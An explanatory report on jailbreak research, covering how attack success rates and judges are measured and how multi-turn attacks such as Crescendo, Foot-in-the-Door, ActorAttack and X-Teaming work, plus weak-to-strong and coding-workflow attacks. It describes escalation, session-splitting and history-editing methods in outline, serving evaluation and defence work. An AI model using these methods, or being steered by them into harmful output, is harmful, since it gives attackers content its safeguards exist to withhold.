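# Multi-turn, weak-to-strong and workflow-specific jailbreak attacks, and whether they transfer between models and deployments

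## Jailbreaks, safeguards and how attack success is measured

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets an AI model to produce content or take actions its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreaks usually target the large language models behind chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service products. These models refuse some plain requests, such as for help with a fraud or a weapon. Many well-known jailbreaks need only one message, but others need more than that. Multi-turn attacks take place over a conversation, weak-to-strong attacks use a less capable or less protected model to help jailbreak a stronger one, and workflow-specific attacks depend on the tools, files and stages of a working process such as a coding session.

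Almost every claim about these attacks relies on the attack success rate. Researchers compute it in several ways, which can give results tens of percentage points apart for the same attack.

### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this probability as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

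That preceding text is called the context. In a chat product, the context opens with a system prompt, a block of instructions from the company that runs the product, followed by the user's text. By the user's fifth message, the context normally also holds the four earlier messages and the model's four replies. Those replies are input like any other text, so an earlier answer changes what the model is likely to write next.

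A refusal is one of many possible continuations of a prompt, each with some probability. Most products choose tokens with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so a model can refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next.

### Where safeguards act

Refusal training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until a refusal becomes the probable continuation after a harmful request. Classifiers work outside the model. An input classifier screens a message before the model receives it, and an output classifier checks the finished or partly finished reply and can block it. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, also covers safety instructions in the system prompt and controls on token choice while the model is generating. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) recommends combining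 filters with defences inside the model, because an output filter can fail if a jailbroken model disguises what it writes.

With account-level monitoring, a provider can review one account's requests across many conversations and suspend the account. Published experiments contain little about this safeguard, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, excluded proprietary models partly because harmful queries frequently triggered account suspensions.

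Most published success rates therefore describe only some of these layers. Conley and Chang (2026) state in *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study of 15 proprietary models, that their figures cover base-model behaviour, not products with their own system prompts, content filters or surrounding software. A high success rate against a bare model is evidence about its refusal training, but it provides much less evidence about a deployment, meaning the model together with its prompt, settings, filters, tools and permissions.

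### What an attacker can reach

An attacker with text-only access can send messages and read replies, as any customer can. Xu and colleagues call this the black-box setting, and most of the attacks in their survey need only this access. Even a refusal helps the attacker, who can adapt the next message to it.

Some interfaces also return token probabilities, which give an attacker much finer feedback than the text alone. They can show that a change in wording made a refusal less probable, even if the model still refuses.

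Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has full access to its weights, so they can compute exactly how each input token affects the output and can also alter the model. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) tests, among other techniques, one that edits the weights to remove the internal direction associated with refusal. When someone runs a private copy, no provider monitors their account and they have no filter to get past. An attacker may also combine levels of access in one attack, with the full weights of a small model but only text access to a large one.

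### What an attack success rate counts

Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys judged attacks by success rate alone. Studies define that rate differently. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the share of test cases that elicit the harmful behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many studies instead report the share of attack goals (harmful requests) met, and that the attacker may have tried each goal many times.

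A hypothetical test shows how much the choices about measuring success matter. A researcher tries the same attack ten times on each of 100 harmful requests and collects 1,000 replies from a model. The model does not refuse in 240 replies, which cover 70 of the requests. Only 60 replies, covering 30 requests, contain a specific, usable answer.

| What the judge accepts | Share of 1,000 attempts | Share of 100 requests with at least one success in ten tries |
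|---|---|---|
| Any reply that does not refuse (lenient) | 24% | 70% |
| Only a reply with usable content (strict) | 6% | 30% |

All four figures are correct, and the researcher could publish any of them as the attack success rate.

Repeated attempts can raise an attack's measured success rate even if no single attempt becomes more likely to work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, where the chance rises to about 60% over 90 attempts. The formula does not describe attacks that learn from earlier failures.

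Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison with this flaw. One attack, which varies the model's sampling settings, scored 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat, while another, which optimises a string of characters, scored 31%. The first score was based on the best of 392 replies per request and the second on a single reply, so the gap does not show which attack is better.

The same problem affects comparisons with no attack at all. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording. None succeeded under any of their three judges with one reply per request, but with 100 replies per request, the strict judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test on 160 requests from an earlier study, sampling 50 replies to each at a high temperature, and reached 83%. The best purpose-built jailbreak in the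 earlier study reached 88% on the same model, under a somewhat different judge. Some of the 83% probably comes from mild requests, since Chouldechova and colleagues say that many of the 160, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, don't violate any reasonable reading of a provider's policy. Even so, an attack that takes many tries should have to outperform repeating the original request the same number of times.

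The **judge** is the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as a success. The crudest automated judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts their absence as a jailbreak. In an example from Davis and colleagues, a model asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent replied with a warning about poisoning, and the phrase-matcher wrongly recorded a successful attack.

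Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a stricter rule:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does a reply that agrees to help but offers nothing specific or convincing. Phrase-matching overstated success by an average of 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale compared with human ratings of 1,361 replies, while the new rule was off by 0.01. Phrase-matching overstates success partly because jailbreaks that get past refusal training tend to make the model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues re-ran an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic, for which its inventors had claimed 43% success against GPT-4, and found the outputs generally vacuous or incoherent.

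Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern two years later on three small open-weight models. Under phrase-matching, attacks using rarely spoken languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases, the highest rate of the eight attacks tested. Under a judge following the StrongREJECT instructions, their success rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. Of 50 replies the researchers examined from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

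How strict a measure of attack success should be depends partly on its purpose. HarmBench counts a reply as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote would not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its competence, which suits a study of refusal training. The StrongREJECT rule is better suited to estimating what a criminal would gain.

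**Errors by the judge.** Two judges given the same instructions can disagree badly. When Davis and colleagues kept the judging prompt fixed and changed only the judge model, the reported success rate for one attack went from 6% to 88%. The judge also guided the attack in these runs, so differences between the attacks themselves may explain part of the gap.

Estimates of judge accuracy depend heavily on which replies researchers use to test the judges. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), three human experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time. Phrase-matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, and the classifier from HarmBench 78.3%. Two general-purpose models used as judges, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, agreed with the experts more often than either. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which used 6,642 human labels, found that several specialised judges did little better than chance. Those labels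 covered only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The finding is best read as a warning about attacks that generate replies in bulk and keep whatever the judge flags. In one of the paper's comparisons, an attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request appeared to be the strongest, but it was the weakest after correction for false positives.

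Judge error can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose the true rate is 50% for two models and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it catches 90% of successes on one model and miscounts 30% of failures, it will report 60%. If the figures for the other model are 76% and 16%, it will report 46%. Any claim that an attack carries over from one model to another compares rates across targets, so it inherits this problem.

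The success rate of multi-turn attacks can be calculated per attack or per conversation. Conley and Chang counted 6,986 attacks within 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 per conversation, and report the share of attacks that succeeded. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports the share of conversations that were jailbroken. If one of five attacks in a conversation works, the success rate for that conversation is 20% by the first method and 100% by the second.

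Multi-turn attacks are also harder to judge. *MultiBreak* (2026), a set of multi-turn tests, reports that two judges' success rates differed by about 30% on two of its target models. The judge in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) matched the majority human label on 98 of 100 conversations, but both the judge and the humans looked only at the model's last reply. The paper acknowledges that this may undercount attacks that spread harmful content over several replies.

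### Two older test sets

AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, is a list of about 500 short harmful instructions. HarmBench, from 2024, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and a standard procedure for using them to test attacks and defences. Both remain in use. Nguyen and colleagues and Davis and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench in 2026, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* drew on HarmBench.

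Critics have also faulted the requests themselves. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for instructions for a bomb, and a practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) said many of its prompts differ only superficially. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), both sets overuse openly alarming phrases that even minimally skilled bad actors rarely use. A model that refuses because of such phrases may score well and still answer the same request when it is worded calmly.

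HarmBench's larger omission is that it tests only one prompt and one response, leaving out everything after the first reply. Its standard procedure always picks the most probable token, so it does not measure what repeated attempts would yield. One hundred of its behaviours include accompanying text, such as a personal profile or a document, which is a step towards realistic use, but none of them gives the model tools or a task with several stages.

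### One example of each family

In a multi-turn attack, a user might begin with general questions about a sensitive subject, which the model answers as it should. Each later question builds on the model's previous reply. Eventually the model gives a detail that it would have refused to give if the user had asked for it in the first message.

In a weak-to-strong attack, someone might run a small open-weight model at home with its refusals removed. The small model lacks the knowledge to answer the harmful request, but it can message a large commercial assistant, read the replies and revise its approach without a person writing the text.

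A workflow-specific attack could target a coding assistant that can read a project's files and run its programs. The files make harmful content look like a missing part of the project, and the assistant writes it while finishing the job. The same model might well refuse if a user asked for that content in an ordinary chat.

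## What makes an attack multi-turn

In a multi-turn attack, at least two messages and the target's replies to them contribute to the outcome. Researchers usually don't use the term for sending the same refused request ten times, or for pasting a long invented conversation into a single message.

*MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of these attacks, gives the simplest formal definition. At turn t, the attacker sends a prompt, qₜ. The target's reply, rₜ, depends on that prompt and on Hₜ₋₁, the history of earlier prompts and replies. The new prompt and reply then join the history. Early replies need not be harmful, since the attacker may only want them to supply background or make the subject seem ordinary.

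### The loop of attacker, target and judge

That definition covers a single conversation, but some attackers run several and use what they learned in earlier ones. *SoK: Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition, whose three roles are an attacker, a target (called the victim, V) and a judge (J).

| Symbol | Meaning |
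|---|---|
| T | The attacker's harmful aim |
| N | The most turns the attacker may use |
| Kₜ | The number of conversations running at turn t |
| qₖ,ₜ and rₖ,ₜ | The message and reply in conversation k at turn t |
| Hₖ,ₜ | The history of conversation k, including any system prompt it started with |
| ℋₜ | All the histories together |
| σₜ | The attacker's current strategy |
| μ | How the attacker chooses or revises the strategy |
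| π | How the attacker writes the next message |
| Sₜ | Information shared between conversations (empty if there is only one) |
| Φ | How the attacker updates that shared information |
| Ω | How the output for judging is picked out or put together |
| Oₜ and sₜ | That output and the judge's score for it |
| τ | The score that counts as success |

Each turn has five stages. The sign ~ means "drawn from a range of possibilities", and the draw depends on the terms after the bar.

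1. The attacker settles on a strategy, given the previous one and everything that has happened: σₜ ~ μ(· | σₜ₋₁, ℋₜ₋₁, Sₜ₋₁).
2. The attacker writes a message for each conversation: qₖ,ₜ ~ π(· | T, Hₖ,ₜ₋₁, σₜ, Sₜ₋₁).
3. The target replies: rₖ,ₜ ~ V(· | qₖ,ₜ, Hₖ,ₜ₋₁). The message and reply join that conversation's history.
4. The attacker updates the shared information: Sₜ = Φ(Sₜ₋₁, ℋₜ).
5. The judge scores the output against the aim: Oₜ = Ω(ℋₜ) and sₜ = J(Oₜ, T).

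The attack succeeds at the first turn where sₜ ≥ τ. If no turn up to N reaches that score, it fails.

In the formulas for stages 2 and 3, the attacker uses the aim, the strategy and the shared information to write each message, while the target has only the latest message and the history of one conversation. An attacker can therefore pursue a harmful aim through messages that each look harmless.

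The success rule also affects measurement. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues score replies from 1 to 5 in their own experiments and count 4 or more as a success, whereas X-Teaming, described below, requires a 5, so a conversation that peaks at 4 counts as a jailbreak only under the first rule. Each turn also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly marks 5% of harmless replies as successes, and its errors are independent, it will record a false success in about 40% of harmless ten-turn conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Finally, a limit on turns per conversation does not limit the total number of messages, since an attacker who runs four conversations of five turns each sends 20 messages.

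In many automated attacks, the judge's score also guides the attacker's next message, so a second judge that wasn't used in the attack is useful for checking the results.

### Four overlapping dimensions

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues counted an attack as a core multi-turn method if it involved at least two attacker messages with the target's replies, or if it coordinated several conversations or sessions towards a jailbreak. They excluded single prompts containing invented dialogues and attacks prepared in advance and then sent as one request. They also excluded studies of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) or of tampering with a model's memory, unless those studies tested for a jailbreak. Their literature search, last updated on August 10, 2026, found 60 separate records, of which 45 were core methods, 11 were surveys, benchmarks or similar works, and four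 failed their criteria.

They sort the 45 methods by how the attacker organises the harmful aim, and one method can have several labels.

In **escalating dialogue**, the content of earlier messages makes a later request seem like a natural continuation of the conversation. The term also covers splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions within one conversation.

**Revising the strategy** concerns the plan behind the messages (σ in the loop). An attacker may use the judge's scores to search for a better plan, or have a model reason about why the last attempt failed. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues also include plans that are fixed in advance and never change, so the category is broader than its name suggests.

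An attack that **branches into several conversations** counts as multi-turn only if the attacker coordinates them. Tempest, for example, explores a tree of possible conversations and carries the target model's partial concessions from one branch to others. Trying several independently written prompts does not count.

An attacker can **split a task across separate sessions** and combine the outputs elsewhere, so no single session has to contain anything plainly harmful. A safeguard would have to link the sessions to notice the attack.

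Of the 45 methods listed, roughly 40 are labelled as escalating the dialogue and roughly 30 as revising the strategy, but only eight branch and only three split the attacker's goal across sessions. Most of what researchers know about multi-turn attacks therefore comes from single conversations.

The labels also involve some judgement. Two reviewers, working independently, agreed on 40 of the 45 labels and settled the other five by discussion. Most of their disagreements were about whether the attacker changed strategy during the attack or only while preparing it, and whether several branches were coordinated.

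### Crescendo and three later methods

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, April 2024) describes Crescendo, the best-known early example of a multi-turn attack. The attacker starts with a general question, then escalates by referring to the target's own replies, revising the strategy along the way. Because the target writes most of the sensitive material, the attacker's messages can stay short and innocuous.

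Multi-turn attacks existed before Crescendo. In February 2024, *Foot In The Door* proposed an automated attack based on the psychological finding that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Russinovich and colleagues also compare Crescendo to this effect and cite earlier multi-turn work, but later researchers tend to treat Crescendo as the starting point. For example, *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) credits it with pioneering incremental escalation.

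When the target refuses a question, the automated version of Crescendo deletes that question from the conversation, so the target continues from a history with no refusal in it. The software keeps the question in the attacker's own record, which shows what failed. The final transcript can therefore be shorter than the exchange that produced it, which complicates any count of turns.

Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced Foot-in-the-Door in *Foot-In-The-Door*. It is separate from the February 2024 method of the same name. An attacker model drafts a series of escalating requests before the conversation starts and adds intermediate steps if the target refuses. The method is labelled only as escalating dialogue, although it arguably also revises its strategy somewhat when the target refuses.

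ActorAttack, later renamed ActorBreaker, starts from people, books or other things connected with the harmful subject (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024, *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*). An attacker model drafts the whole conversation in advance, using predicted replies from the target. Adapting the draft to the real replies is optional. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues classify the attack as both escalating dialogue and revising the strategy, but Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, put it among the pre-planned methods.

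*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the attacker's work among four components. One plans, one writes the messages, one scores each reply and one rewrites messages when the score falls. The planner can draft up to 50 plans for one harmful request, but the method is not labelled as branching because each plan leads to its own conversation. GPT-4o scored replies during the attack and was also the main judge of the results. HarmBench's classifier agreed with GPT-4o 84.5% of the time, and LlamaGuard 3, another safety classifier, agreed about 69% of the time.

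Studies of the same attack can differ in how many turns and retries they allow. When Russinovich and colleagues tested Crescendo, they allowed ten rounds per conversation and up to ten rewordings after refusals, and ran the attack ten times on each task. Against GPT-4, an average of 56.2% of runs succeeded, but the attack succeeded at least once on 98% of the 50 tasks. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) also tested Crescendo, but with five turns and one chance to go back after a refusal. A weak result under those settings would be poor evidence that the original attack had stopped working.

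Published success rates for the same attack and target differ widely. For Crescendo against GPT-4o on HarmBench requests, Ren and colleagues report 62%, while Rahman and colleagues report 46%. For ActorAttack against the same model, Ren and colleagues report 84.5% using three conversations per request, but Weng and colleagues got 53% on 80 HarmBench requests. The papers don't isolate the cause, which could be the sample of requests, the judge, the attack settings or the version of the target.

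*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published multi-turn success rates, for reasons like these. It recommends that researchers state the maximum number of turns, whether they reset the conversation between trials, whether the attacker could see hidden signals from the safeguards, and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

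The label matters partly because a defence can do well against single messages and badly against conversations, so a researcher who classed single-message attacks as multi-turn could easily overestimate how well it handles conversations. Circuit breakers, for example, train a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Earlier tests found that this defence cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks on a model with the same defence were scored as successes. The true gap may be smaller, because the two figures come from different studies and the automated scorers in the later one did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

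In borderline cases, an attack is best counted as multi-turn if the target's earlier replies stay in the conversation and affect what it writes next, or if they form part of the harmful result, as when an attacker splits a task across sessions. It is not enough for the replies to teach the attacker what to try next, because almost every automated attack involves learning from failure, including those that send one message at a time.

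| Case | What the earlier replies contribute | Multi-turn? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a refused request in new chats | Nothing | No |
| Repeating it in the same chat | The refusals stay in the history | Formally yes, but best used as a baseline |
| One prompt containing an invented dialogue | Nothing, since the attacker wrote them | No |
| Many examples in one long prompt | Nothing | No |
| A real conversation rewritten as one prompt | Material for the attacker's rewrite | No, as delivered |
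| A search over many tries, each in a new chat | Lessons for the attacker | No |
| A real conversation from which only the last message is reused | Lessons for the attacker | The search is, the reused message is not |

When an attacker repeats a refused request in new chats, each try is a separate one-shot attack, and the formula for repeated attempts in the previous section applies if the tries are independent. Ten requests and ten refusals in the same chat meet the two-message rule of Li, Wulianghai and colleagues. However, Li and colleagues describe multi-turn jailbreaks as qualitatively different from repeating or rephrasing one request, and they use repetition as a control in their experiments. This is sensible, because a researcher who counts repetition as a multi-turn attack has nothing to compare a planned conversation with.

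A model receives its earlier replies as ordinary input, so a forged reply can look much the same to it as a real one, if an attacker can insert it. Users of some programming interfaces can rewrite what the model said, but users of an ordinary chat website can't. For this reason, Li, He and colleagues require every earlier reply in their own attack to be the target's actual output. Success rates based on forged replies apply to attackers with more access than most customers have.

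The published classifications are not fully consistent on this point. According to Li, He and colleagues, the ASJA method optimises invented dialogue histories and needs full control over the conversation. If so, it appears not to meet the criterion used by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, who nonetheless include it among their 45 core methods.

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Li, He and colleagues classify it as multi-turn, while Rahman and colleagues and Ren and colleagues classify it as single-turn. The single-turn label fits better, because the target model replies only once and an input filter can check the entire attack before it reaches the model.

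An attack's length is a poor guide to whether it is multi-turn. The many-shot attack uses a single message, but when Russinovich and colleagues tried to reproduce it with 128 examples, the input came to about 33,000 tokens, too long for the version of GPT-4 they were using. Successful X-Teaming conversations, which are multi-turn, averaged between roughly 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, depending on the target.

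A technique called M2S rewrites a multi-turn dialogue as a single prompt. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues exclude attacks that are prepared in advance and sent as one request, which would rule out M2S. The rewritten prompt can include information from all the earlier turns, so its success does not show that those turns were useless. A fair count of the messages used would include those that produced the original dialogue as well as the one finally sent.

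**Searching over many tries.** PAIR uses an attacker model to write a prompt, read the target's reply and improve the prompt. The search may take many queries, but the prompt it finds works as a single message. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) describes PAIR as "single-step yet multi-iterative", and Rahman and colleagues use it as a single-turn baseline. The related method TAP searches over a tree of prompts. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues cite TAP as the standard example of branching but leave it out of their 45 methods, which shows how hard it is to distinguish a branching conversation from an organised search for one prompt.

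The hardest case is an attacker who succeeds through a real conversation when the last message alone would have been enough. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how often this happens. They removed messages from the beginning of successful attacks, then sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation and let the target write new replies. The "effective horizon" is the smallest number of final messages needed to reach about the same score as the original attack.

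They report this number as a share of the original messages. For a two-message attack, the share is 0.5 if the last message is enough and 1 if the attack needs both. The average was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, a method that trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of these attacks, respectively. Among 111 successful five-turn X-Teaming attacks, the average share was 0.51, or between two and three of the five messages. Some of the shortening may be luck, because each length tested gives the attack another chance to succeed, at least where the target's replies vary between runs.

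On a strict reading, many successes that researchers record as multi-turn are one-shot attacks, though Wei and colleagues caution that the attacker may have needed the earlier turns to discover the later messages. Researchers should use the full conversation to estimate the effort of finding an attack, and test the last message by itself in a new chat to see how easily someone else could reuse it.

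## Whether a conversation adds anything beyond more attempts

A ten-message conversation gives an attacker ten chances to get a harmful answer. If conversations succeed more often than single prompts, those extra chances might explain the whole difference. Alternatively, the conversation might change the model's behaviour, so that it answers a request it would refuse in a new chat. Experiments support both explanations, and how much each contributes seems to vary a lot with the model and the attack.

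### The measured gap

In a May 2026 study for Cisco, Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Success rates across the models ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single prompts on at least ten of the models, but much less often on Amazon's three Nova models.

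| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning off) | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

These figures do not isolate the effect of conversation, because the two tests used different prompts. Cisco's researchers chose the single prompts partly for their high success rates, and many already contained a jailbreak technique, such as impersonation. The multi-turn attacks used five types of strategy, including Crescendo and role-play. The Nova results suggest that this difference matters a good deal. If the conversations had opened with the single-turn prompts, and a success at any point had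 counted, they could hardly have succeeded less often than those prompts alone.

The multi-turn rates are also measured per attack. Conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each, so rates per conversation would probably be higher. The study's confidence intervals treat every attack as an independent trial, which may make them too narrow. If each model received an equal share, GPT-5.4 faced about 466 attacks in 97 conversations. That gives a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points, or about ±9 if attacks in the same conversation always succeed or fail together. Neither margin is large enough to explain GPT-5.4's 22-point rise.

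Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding that ordinary safety tests miss something. The study also used success labels from Cisco's own testing process without rechecking them.

Results depended far more on the model than on the strategy. Across all 15 models, the five strategy families ranged only from 20.04% (Crescendo) to 29.89% (role-play). Within each strategy family, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

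A gap in average success rates can also come mostly from one type of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tested AI agents that authorise payments against seven categories of attack. The agents carried out the attacker's transaction in 10 of 38,204 single-turn attempts and 130 of 36,436 multi-turn attempts, roughly a 14-fold difference in rate. But 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes came from a single category, in which attackers forged records. Without that category, the difference is about twofold, based on only 9 single-turn and 18 multi-turn successes.

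### How far extra attempts could go

Ten independent attempts with a 5% chance of success each have about a 40% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰). By the same formula, about ten single-turn attempts would match GPT-5.4's multi-turn success rate, and about seven would match Gemini 3 Pro's. The size of the gaps Cisco found therefore does not by itself show that conversation has any effect beyond that of more attempts.

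However, when the average chance of success is 5%, ten independent tries can succeed on at most 40% of requests, and they reach 40% only if all requests are equally hard. If half of the requests have a 10% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but only about 33% of requests succeed within ten tries. If one request in 20 always succeeds and the rest never do, the rate stays at 5% after ten tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that applying the formula to an average over different requests does not generally give the right overall rate.

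One remedy is to let the probability vary. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that each request's chance of success comes from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected success rate after N tries is then

1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. With α = 0.5 and β = 9.5, for example, the average chance is 5% and ten tries give about 31%.

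Success rates on real requests can be too uneven for a single Beta curve to fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports up to 100 attempts at each harmful request, using an attack that combined more than one technique. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while a large share never succeeded. Retrying does little for requests at either extreme. To fit these results, the paper adds a group of requests with zero chance of success to the Beta curve.

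Attempts within one conversation are not independent either. Refusals stay in the history and may make further refusals more likely, so ten messages in one conversation could be less likely to succeed than ten new chats. But the attacker can learn from each reply, which could make the single conversation more likely to succeed.

Extra attempts explain much of the apparent advantage of some multi-turn attacks over others. *MT-JailBench* compares five attacks under two budgets. One is generous and based on the attacks' original papers, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. The other limits every attack to ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. The table gives the results for 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-5. Chain of Attack sends messages that move gradually closer in meaning to the harmful request, and ActorBreaker is the later name of ActorAttack.

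| Attack | Generous budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

X-Teaming and ActorBreaker lost around half of their success when they could no longer restart with a new plan, while Crescendo lost none. Foot-in-the-Door did well with the smaller budget but lost most of its success when three judges had to agree, which suggests that its own judge was too lenient. The attack with the lowest score in the first column had the second-highest score in the last column.

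The benchmark also compared two ways of using repeated runs. One reused Crescendo's fixed strategy every time and relied on randomness to vary the conversation, while the other followed a new X-Teaming plan on each run. Their final success rates were similar, but the Crescendo version needed fewer runs to reach them. Running a good attack several times seems to replace much of the elaborate planning. All of these attacks are conversations, though, so the results provide little evidence about whether a conversation beats the same number of single prompts.

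### Escalation compared with repetition

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a conversation's content from the effect of its length. They put 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to four models in three ways. The direct attacker asked once. The persistent attacker repeated the request after each refusal, with minor rewording. The escalating attacker built up to the request with Foot-in-the-Door. The last two had up to ten turns. A request counted as a success if GPT-4o, the judge, scored any reply at least 4 out of 5.

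The last column below is a calculation, not part of their experiment. It gives the chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds, assuming each try at every request has the direct request's average success rate.

| Target | Direct | Persistence | Escalation | Ten independent tries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | over 99% |
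| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Persistence did little better than asking once, while escalation did far better on all four models. This is good evidence that Foot-in-the-Door's success does not come from the number of messages.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the retry explanation as a whole, because the persistent attacker apparently stayed in one conversation, with its refusals still in the history, rather than making ten attempts in ten new chats. The calculated rates for ten new chats are close to the escalation rates on three models and well above them on DeepSeek-V3. These are upper limits, and the true rates could be much lower because requests vary in difficulty. On GPT-4o, a true rate of 20% would suggest that escalation adds a lot to retrying, while 65% would suggest that it adds little. A control with new chats would show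 which is closer to the truth.

Measured success also depends on the judge. In the *MT-JailBench* tests with generous budgets, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% under its own judge to 17.6% when three judges had to agree. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues used a different judge, so their 71% may be more reliable than the 86.8%. They also used the same judge for all three conditions, which makes the comparison fairer, but it would still be biased if the judge made more mistakes on the suggestive but incomplete answers that a gradual conversation tends to produce.

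Another experiment tested whether the order of the questions matters, using a scripted attack whose preparatory questions were labelled by how harmful they were. The three conditions had the same number of turns and differed only in how the questions were arranged: from mild to more harmful, mild throughout, or in random order.

| Target | Rising | Mild throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
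| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The survey describes the rising order as the strongest on every model, but it tied with mild questions on both Vicuna models and with the random order on Mistral. The test used only 50 final requests, so each is worth two percentage points. The rising order beat the next-best arrangement by two requests on Qwen2, three on Gemma-2-9B and four on ChatGLM. It clearly beat both alternatives only on Llama-3, where it led by 17 requests.

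On Vicuna, mild preparation worked as well as escalation, while the random order made most attacks fail, perhaps because a harmful question came too early. So preparation may sometimes matter even without escalation. However, all seven targets are older open-weight models, and Vicuna dates from 2023, so these results are a poor guide to current commercial systems.

The survey also varied the number of people or things from which ActorAttack builds its conversations. Using more of them raised the success rate on all three targets, with diminishing returns, as one would expect from extra attempts. Another test kept the number at three but removed the step in which the attacker model rehearses the conversation, and the success rate fell substantially. For this attack, the content of the conversation seems to matter more than the number of starting points.

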